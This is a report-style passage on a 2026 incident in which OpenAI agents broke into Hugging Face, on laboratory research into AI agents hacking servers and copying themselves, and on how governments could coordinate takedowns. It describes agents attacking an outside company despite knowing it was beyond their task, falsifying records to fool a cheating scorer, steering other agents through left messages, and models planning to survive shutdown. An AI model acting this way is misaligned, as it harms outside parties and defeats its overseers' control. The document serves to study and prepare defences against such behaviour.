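Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, argues that the incident mainly shows poor engineering, because OpenAI turned off its own safeguards, built a faulty test environment and then described the result in a way that advertised its models. She thinks proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act address the wrong problem, and would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to outsiders. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), says the agent did what it was asked, by cheating, and did not go rogue.

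Covino and colleagues instead see the incident as a clear warning that AI systems are becoming harder to control. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed his call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI.

Klonick and Woodward made their arguments in July, before the detailed reports came out, and some of the later evidence supports them. OpenAI had missed several warnings, and the test was partly broken. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to break into its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and setup from its products.

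Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Some also falsified parts of their own records because they expected an automated scorer to check for cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security problem but now attributes it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

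Klonick's image of a door left open fits the Irregular cases better than this incident, where the agents had to find previously unknown flaws. Bad engineering explains why OpenAI failed to contain its agents, but not why hundreds of them chose to attack an outside company. Better-built tests would prevent many such incidents, but they would not stop an agent that someone runs outside a test.

### Why this was an easy case

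The agents depended on models that ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI wanted to stop the agents and needed no warrant or foreign consent to do so. It reported that it had shut down the main model's family by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

Nobody has reported that the agents copied their models to outside machines, and Anthropic says none of its models did so in its three cases. OpenAI's agents did leave a program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched their commands, and they used accounts on four other online services. The program and accounts could have complicated a clean-up, but they could not have replaced the models if OpenAI had switched those off.

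Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison, worries about a kind of spread that doesn't require copying models. The agents left messages that changed what other agents did. He argues that if personal AI assistants passed on such instructions by email or in shared documents, the assistants would have the ingredients of a worm. Stopping it might require many companies to act at once, as with Glassworm's four channels.

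At first, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a company's hosted model or an open-weight one. If it had been an open-weight model on servers rented under a false name, no developer could have switched it off, and police would have had to find and seize the servers.

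## How fast AI agents can copy themselves, and how fast a response must be

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because their models ran on its own computers. An agent that copied its model to each new machine could multiply while police were still looking for it. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described this danger in 2024 as rogue replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) summarises METR's account as describing autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such agents could sustain themselves if each copy obtained at least as much computing power as it used, and their numbers would grow if each obtained more.

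In 2024 no model was known to manage every step of copying itself. Researchers have since shown in laboratories that agents can break into poorly protected machines and install working copies of themselves, sometimes in less than an hour. Nobody has measured how fast such agents would multiply on the real internet, although that speed largely determines how quickly governments would have to act.

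### The first copying tests

The earliest tests did not require an AI system to break into another machine. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai linked two machines over a local network, and an AI system on the first installed a working copy of itself on the second. Both machines had mid-range graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that large AI models need to run at a useful speed. Three months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), by Pan, Dai and colleagues at the same university, reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. In some cases a system did so without explicit instructions, or planned how to survive a shutdown command.

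*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the British AI Security Institute, splits self-replication into 201 smaller tasks, which cover obtaining resources, getting a model's files out of the company that holds them, installing the model elsewhere and keeping it running there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. But a model that can do each step separately may still fail to do them all in a row.

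A model that can copy itself may not try to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computing cluster. The AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even though models' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Current models probably have no lasting drive to spread, but a person can still instruct them to.

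### Adding the break-in

An agent that spreads to other people's machines usually has to break in first. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested this step alone. They gave 19 models only the address of a server and a limit such as 40 minutes or 40 steps. Each of the 300 servers ran one program with a known security flaw alongside one or three programs without any. With three tries per server, the models took control of 10.7 to 69.3 per cent of them, and models that did better on general tests tended to take control of more. The models did not have to copy themselves, move further into a network or avoid defenders, so the figures measure only how often the initial break-in succeeds.

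Air and colleagues at the security lab Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by telling each agent to break into a prepared server, copy an AI model and its supporting software onto it, and start the model there. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Took full control of the server | Ended with a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
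| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 58% | 33% |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, but its refusals were inconsistent, and people can train them out of an open-weight model. The Claude models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than themselves because they have no access to their own model files. All three Claude models broke into the server easily, and the rise from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months came from getting better at installing the model.

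In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen model spread along a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, and no human intervened after the first instruction. India is not a party to the Budapest Convention, so within three hours police following the agent would have reached a country where they could not use that treaty's channels.

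The chain grew by one copy at a time because each copy had only one prepared target. If every copy kept making more, the number would keep doubling. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade has published a simulator of the worst case. According to Live in the Future, the simulator gives 13,000 copies within twelve hours, or a doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper bound. It would be a poor basis for planning because, on the real internet, most copies would at some point have no other weak machine with a suitable GPU within reach.

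Real servers would also be harder to take over. Each of Palisade's test servers had a single simple flaw, no active defences and easily accessible login details, and the agent already had the name of its target.

### A worm that spread for a week

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let an agent find its own targets on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. Each machine had at least one known weakness. On average over 15 seven-day runs, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4.

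Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so owners could stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks used. This worm made a separate plan for each machine. Only 44 per cent of its attempts to take control succeeded, but when one copy failed, another could try again. It also exploited flaws that became public after its model was trained, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their model queries to a machine that had one.

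The worm took about five days to reach half the network. It spread more slowly than older worms because it had to query its model hundreds of times for each target. Its growth was roughly linear at first, at about three machines a day, and then slowed. Growth would have sped up if every copy had kept spreading at the same rate, but in such a small network, the copies may have begun to run short of easy targets almost immediately.

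Most of the test conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had a weakness and could reach every other, and none had antivirus software or active monitoring. On their website, Guan and colleagues say that even basic division of the network into separate parts would substantially limit the worm. The main runs also used a shared pool of GPUs, so the worm did not have to install its model on each new GPU machine. In a separate test, it managed to do so in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts. But the worm's model was small and is now more than a year old, so a current one would probably make fewer mistakes.

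Other features of the worm would make a takedown difficult. Its copies can break back into machines that defenders have cleaned, and several times a copy rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. The team had to put all its containment outside the simulated machines, where the worm could not change it.

### Criminals as the nearer danger

Some experts expect people to misuse such agents well before an agent escapes on its own. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence says the more realistic concern for now is criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks. He also thinks the most powerful models currently can't feasibly copy themselves, because they need so much computing power. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would look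 suspicious. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could in principle detect such transfers, but point out that companies that work with AI make them routinely.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, also concentrate on human attackers. They think the main obstacle to a very damaging worm is finding "elite exploits", ways into widely used software that need no action by the user and give the attacker extensive control. The WannaCry worm of 2017 used a leaked one that the American National Security Agency had developed. It hit hundreds of thousands of computers, and a kill switch that its code contained by accident halted it after seven hours.

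Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such exploits. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so the result is a rough guide at best.

Guan and colleagues' worm needed no sophisticated exploit, but every machine on its network was vulnerable. On the internet, an agent limited to known flaws would probably spread much more slowly than WannaCry, though one that could find new flaws in common software might not.

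The experts are probably right that a criminal is likely to release such an agent first, but the agent could still escape the criminal's control. Guan and colleagues' worm took no commands after it started, and a criminal who released something similar might be unable to stop it.

### What a delay of three weeks would mean

If the number of copies doubles every *d* days and nobody removes any, then after *T* days there are 2^(*T*/*d*) times as many as at the start. For example, if the number doubles every two days and the response comes after 21 days, it has doubled 10.5 times, and responders face about 1,450 copies for each one at the start.

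The two-day doubling time is an assumption, since nobody has measured one outside a laboratory. Palisade's simulator implies less than an hour under ideal conditions, while Guan and colleagues' worm did not double at a steady rate. At its average pace over the first five days, the worm would have reached only about 70 machines in three weeks, if that many had been available. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If copies doubled every ten days, their number would only about quadruple in three weeks.

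Much of the delay may pass before anyone detects the problem. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and OpenAI took eleven days to notice in July. If the number of copies doubled every two days, there would be 32 times as many after ten days, before anyone had sent the first request to a foreign government. The number would then grow about 11-fold each week. Responders would have to find the machine running each copy, and might need another warrant or another country's help for each one.

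The same reasoning shows how long a takedown would help. If it removes a share *c* of the copies, the survivors have to multiply by 1/(1 − *c*) to get back to the earlier number, which takes log₂(1/(1 − *c*)) doublings of *d* days each. After a takedown that removes 90 per cent, for example, the surviving copies must grow tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings.

| Share removed | Days to regrow if copies double every 2 days | Every 10 days | Every 30 days |
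|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5.5 | 27 | 82 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 33 | 100 |
| 95% | 8.6 | 43 | 130 |
| 99% | 13.3 | 66 | 199 |

Removing 99 per cent of the copies delays their return to the original number only twice as long as removing 90 per cent. Two takedowns in quick succession that each remove 90 per cent would work as well as one that removes 99 per cent, provided the second can reach the survivors. Governments might therefore do better to act quickly and repeat the operation than to spend months preparing a thorough one.

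To shrink the population of copies, responders would have to repeat the takedown before the copies had regrown. If the population doubled every two days and each takedown removed 90 per cent of it, they would have to do this more than once a week. Recent rounds of Operation Endgame have been five to seven months apart. At five-month intervals, takedowns that removed 90 per cent of copies could hold back only a system that took at least 45 days to double.

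### Copies in countries that do not help

An uncooperative jurisdiction is a state that cannot or will not act on another state's request. If a tenth of the copies run in such states, and other governments can remove copies only on their own territory, a takedown can remove at most 90 per cent of them, however well those governments work together.

In the hypothetical network, waiting six months for country D raised the share that police could lawfully clean from 85 to 95 per cent. Against an agent that doubled every two days, D's help would add only about three days to the time the agent needed to regrow. A takedown that reached only the share that the PlugX campaign did, less than 6 per cent, would set the agent back by about four hours.

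Governments could also remove a smaller share of the copies with each takedown. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, 100 of them in uncooperative jurisdictions, and a tenth of all new copies end up there too. The first takedown removes the other 900. By the time the total has returned to 1,000, 190 copies are in uncooperative jurisdictions, so the second takedown can remove only 81 per cent. The third can remove 73 per cent. The total takes 6.6 days to return to 1,000 after the first takedown, 4.8 days after the second and 3.8 days after the third.

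Frequent takedowns alone would therefore not be enough. Governments would also need to persuade more states to help, or find a technical method that works across borders, as CrowdStrike did with Sality. That method might not work against copies that each carried their own model.

### How a shortage of machines would slow it down

The calculations so far assume an unlimited supply of machines, but the copies would run out, perhaps quite soon. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to spread on the real internet is probably finding servers that have a suitable GPU and that the agent can reach and break into.

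If there were only 500 such machines, growth would slow as the copies filled them. In the logistic curve, the standard model of limited growth, a single copy that at first doubled every two days would become about 370 copies in three weeks, compared with 1,450 without the limit. If a takedown then removed 90 per cent of the copies, they would need just over ten days to recover their earlier number, compared with 6.6 days without the limit.

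When suitable machines are scarce, getting owners to fix them could matter more than repeating the takedown every week. If the owners of the 335 or so cleaned machines also fixed the weaknesses that had let the agent in, it could not reinfect them. Only about 165 suitable machines would be left, too few for the agent to return to its earlier size.

An agent might also rent machines. Air and colleagues estimate that a GPU that can run the smaller Qwen models rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so 1,450 rented copies would cost about $35,000 to $70,000 a day. The agent would have to earn or steal that money, and police could slow it down by freezing its accounts.

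The shortage limits how many machines can run the model, but a worm like Guan and colleagues' can also use ordinary machines. They designated only five of the 33 machines in their network as GPU machines. If defenders shut down every GPU machine the worm used, the remaining copies would have no model to query, much like infected machines whose command server police have seized. Defenders would therefore have good reason to start with the GPU machines. Many of these belong to cloud providers, research centres and large companies, which are easier to contact than thousands of home users. An agent might get around this by using stolen accounts at AI or cloud companies, an option Guan and colleagues deliberately left out, but those companies could close the accounts.

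The shortage of suitable machines is likely to ease. The two smaller Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests are already small enough to run on a high-end consumer GPU, according to size limits estimated by Epoch AI, a research group. As models that can spread become smaller and suitable GPUs become more common, an agent would have more machines to move to, including home computers in countries that do not answer requests for cooperation.

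## Plans and channels for a joint response to a runaway AI system

To stop a fast-spreading agent within hours or days, governments would need to agree in advance who decides, who acts and on what authority. The European Union has a police protocol of this kind for criminal cyberattacks. For AI, researchers have made proposals, the US Congress has a bill it has not passed, and some governments have recently promised to talk to and warn each other.

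### The European police protocol

In 2017 two fast-spreading attacks, the WannaCry worm and NotPetya, hit organisations in many countries, and governments, agencies and companies struggled to coordinate. The EU's member governments responded by adopting the EU Law Enforcement Emergency Response Protocol, according to *CyLEEx19*, a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The protocol sets out who does what in a major cross-border attack and gives police secure channels and 24/7 contact points. It gives the central role to Europol's cybercrime centre, according to a March 2019 Europol announcement reprinted by HSToday.

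The procedure has seven possible stages, and eucrim's *EU Law Enforcement Emergency Response Protocol* lists most of them. Police detect and identify a major attack, classify the threat and set up a coordination centre. They then send early warnings, draw up a plan of action, investigate and analyse the attack, and finally close the emergency response.

National investigators and Europol appear to decide together whether to trigger the protocol. They practised this on 31 October 2019, when 20 investigators and security experts met at Europol's headquarters for a simulated attack in which blackmailers gave a bank five hours to pay. The police came from France, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, and two banks and a security company also took part. According to ENISA, the group worked through most of the protocol's steps. Everyone was in one building, so the exercise was a better test of their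 decisions than of their speed. There seems to be no public record of police activating the protocol for a real attack.

The protocol covers only malicious events that police suspect are criminal, and excludes human error and system failure. Police could still trigger it in the first hours of an AI incident, when they would have good reason to suspect a criminal. If they later found that an agent had escaped from a badly built test, they might have to hand the case to someone else.

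The EU would probably respond to a runaway AI system through the civilian side of its crisis system. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) describes this system and defines a large-scale incident as one that overwhelms one member state or significantly affects at least two. The definition does not mention intent. In such an incident, national computer emergency teams exchange technical details, a network of national crisis authorities called EU-CyCLONe coordinates the response, and ministers take the political decisions. A member state can also request experts from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, who should start work within 24 hours.

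These arrangements are fast by the standards of mutual legal assistance, but they mainly provide information and expert help. The blueprint is a recommendation and leaves the main responsibility with each member state. Europol helps only on request, and computer emergency teams generally cannot seize a server. An agent that ran quietly on rented machines might not count as an incident, because the definition requires an event that compromises data or services. The member states also have no common severity scale yet, and EU-CyCLONe has until June 2027 to agree on one.

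### When an AI incident becomes an emergency

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also report the lack of agreed thresholds as one of their main findings in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the American research organisation RAND. They define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. They found that AI companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear point at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

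OpenAI had this problem a year later, when its on-call staff saw no need to stop the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Preparations for detection were no better. Somani and colleagues report that experts disagree about which abilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs are best. Governments depend largely on developers to test and monitor their own models, which may behave differently in testing than in use. People can also modify open-weight models without anyone monitoring them. Containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices, and firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to stop it.

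The report recommends a shared definition, common criteria for detection, mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and regular exercises at AI companies. It also recommends that governments track computing resources, which would help defenders find the GPU machines that an agent needs. It is less specific about foreign cooperation, recommending better coordination between developers, AI safety institutes and governments.

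Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), of the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, offer a possible set of thresholds in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. They borrowed their method from intelligence agencies, which watch for early signs of an attack. Their signs are seven kinds of behaviour: scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing an unintended goal learned in training, and gradually drifting from intended behaviour.

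| Warning level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | None of the seven behaviours |
| 1, low | Some of them, but only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more behaviours together, or behaviour that is becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
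| 4, severe | Some combination of widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, concealment, measurable harm, and systems that actively undermine safety measures |
| 5, emergency | Controls and corrections fail, and people suffer harm on a large scale |

The scale is hard to apply to the Hugging Face incident. The incident began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But the agents broke into an outside company and some falsified their own records, which fits parts of Level 4. A government using the scale would do better to ignore where an incident began once it affects outsiders.

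Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. They warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. No government has tied a duty to any of the levels, so a move from Level 3 to Level 4 would not by itself require anyone to intervene at a data centre.

### Matching the response to the kind of failure

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) links types of incident to particular containment steps. It considers only catastrophic incidents, and separates those in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A response plan is useful only for the costly ones. For the others, the paper proposes changing infrastructure in advance so that an AI system cannot take it over, for example by giving power stations physical shutdown controls that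 only humans can operate.

He then divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, such as when many systems interact too quickly for people to supervise. Each kind has three classes of response, depending on severity.

| Class | Adversarial | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, counter-AI tools | Automatic kill switches, closed test environments, points where a human must approve |
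| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing power |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

The measures for accidents work like the automatic halts on stock exchanges. Engineers install them beforehand, and they stop the process without waiting for a decision. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could introduce them now with fairly little political difficulty. An adversarial system adapts, so people have to choose each step deliberately and keep the system contained until they have verified that it is gone. If they lifted containment too early, dormant copies could restart.

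An agent can be adversarial in this sense even if its developer released it by mistake. OpenAI's agents replaced the message channel the company had closed, so a single automatic cut-off might not have stopped them either.

The framework is a good way to prepare decisions inside one country. Gruetzemacher says that containing an agent that has crossed borders will require either coordination or violations of other states' sovereignty, but he leaves the geopolitics aside. He also leaves out detection and verification, which a government would have to deal with before it could choose a column in the table.

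### Acting alone

If other governments would not help, the United States could try to act without them. A second RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three methods that might work worldwide and at short notice. The scenario is an extreme one in which an AI system has spread, or will probably spread, around the world and threatens to cause a catastrophe for humanity and destroy the American government.

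One method is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. Buildings offer some protection, and metal siding without windows reduces the field to a tenth of its strength. The only way to find out how well real data centres would withstand a pulse is to set one off.

The number of weapons needed is another problem. A single detonation would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 detonations, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake this for a first strike. The pulses might also destroy the power grids and communications that people would need to fight any surviving copies.

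A global internet shutdown would make it harder for copies of an AI system to spread or coordinate. The American government could try to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes by which other networks reach them, but most of these companies are probably based abroad. It could more easily target the root servers, which computers rely on to translate domain names into numeric addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. If the servers went offline, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI system could avoid lookups by using numeric addresses directly.

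Cutting the physical connections would be more robust but much harder. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would still travel over private lines and satellites.

These shutdowns would not delete any copies of the agent. They would also deprive defenders of their best tools, since sinkholes and remote removal commands need a working internet.

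The third method is to fight the agent with AI tools. Vermeer describes two. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue system and remove it. The hunter could use entire data centres, while its target would be limited to stolen machines. But the hunter might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it too.

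Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work than the other methods, though still highly speculative. They would have to break into computers all over the world, which might include a hospital server that another intruder had already compromised. The legal objections to the Emotet update would therefore apply to them far more strongly.

All three methods would be so damaging or risky that no government could reasonably use them against an agent that was stealing money or computing power. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but concludes that planning with other countries before a crisis would make more of them available. He also stresses prevention, because there may be no effective way to stop such a system once it has spread.

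### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would generally cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

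These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the whole system down. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, the Department of Homeland Security could order its developer to limit the model's abilities, restrict access to it, suspend it or shut it down completely, depending on the threat. The department would act in consultation with the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies would also have to report certain incidents and preserve evidence, including the model itself.

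A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For the smallest companies covered, 25 days at the maximum penalty would equal a year's revenue from the systems concerned. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

The act could stop an agent in many countries at once if the agent depended on a model that an American company hosts, but it would do little about copies that carry their own model. The department can fine a developer in San Francisco, but the developer cannot shut down a model running on someone else's server in another country. In Palisade's experiments, the agents installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. American officials would still have to find each copy and ask the local government for help, and the bill does not oblige foreign governments to give it.

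The bill also would not have solved OpenAI's main problem in July, which was that the company noticed the attack so late. It might have helped afterwards, since a company that had to maintain a tested shutdown procedure would be less likely to overlook a version of the model that was still running.

AI safety groups such as ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation support the bill, while Klonick thinks it addresses the wrong problem. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions on AI could make the United States less competitive. The bill does not appear to have advanced since its introduction.

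### What governments have promised each other

The most useful new link may be between the United States and China. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Through such a channel, American officials could send a list of infected machines to China, which is outside the Budapest Convention. They could also explain that the American government was not behind an attack from American servers. But neither government is publicly known to have promised to answer within a certain time or to shut anything down.

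Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. Such an agreement would cover how armies use AI, and would not help anyone remove an agent from a server even if both sides kept to it.

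The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, deals more directly with incidents. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They also promised outside testing where appropriate. The Next Web reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a company could send an alert months late and still meet its commitment. Google, which took about two months to disclose its own incidents this year, did not sign, and neither did Meta, the United States or China.

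On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The call is not binding, and the timetable looks very optimistic given that the UN's cybercrime treaty has only three ratifications almost two years after the General Assembly adopted it. The emergency provisions of the Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol are more precise than any of these promises, but they are not in force.

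### Should there be a standing joint body?

These channels would let a government send a warning quickly, but someone would still have to assemble a group to act on it. Governments could keep a permanent group, with police, prosecutors, computer emergency teams and contacts at cloud and AI companies on duty at all hours. The best argument for this is that a fast-growing agent might require more than one takedown a week, and partners could not keep up that pace if they had to negotiate each one from the beginning. Europol's permanent cybercrime taskforce is a possible model. Operation Endgame also became faster once the same people had worked together for a while.

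Sovereignty is the most difficult objection. Few states would join a body that could alter computers on their territory against their will, but one that could only give advice would add little to the existing contact points. It would be better for each government to consent in advance to particular measures on its own territory, with the right to withdraw. Sekoia's removal of PlugX also relied on each country's consent, but officials had to work out the legal questions during the operation. Advance consent would allow governments to work them out before an emergency. The body would still have no power over copies of the system in states that refused.

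A member could also misuse the body by describing a dissident group's software or a competitor's AI model as a runaway agent and asking the others to remove it. The body's lists of vulnerable machines would be useful to any intelligence service that wanted to break into those machines. Including China and Russia would increase both risks, but excluding them would put many machines out of reach. The body could reduce these risks by acting only after technical experts from several members had confirmed that a system was copying itself or breaking into computers. Each member should also receive only the list for its own territory and be able to refuse removal requests.

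Checks of this kind would also reduce false alarms, which could be dangerous between rival powers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants advised the American president on a worldwide cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many thought that by then the agents might have spread too far for any effective response. A real government might have to wait as long to learn the source, since nine days passed in July before OpenAI linked its agents to a real attack.

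How certain the body must be before acting depends on the cost of the measure and the loss it could prevent. If a measure costs *C* whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents a loss of *L* when it is real, the measure is worth taking when the probability of a real emergency is higher than *C*/*L*. If suspending one rented server costs $1,000 and could prevent $1 million in damage, a probability of just over 0.1 per cent would justify it. Closing a data centre at a cost of $50 million to prevent $100 million in damage would require a probability above 50 per cent.

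There is usually time for some checking. If copies double every two days, a day's delay results in about 41 per cent more of them, which is tolerable. The body could therefore suspend suspicious servers and accounts immediately, then take a day to examine the evidence before doing anything harder to reverse. It could act before settling who was to blame, because suspending a server does not require accusing another government.
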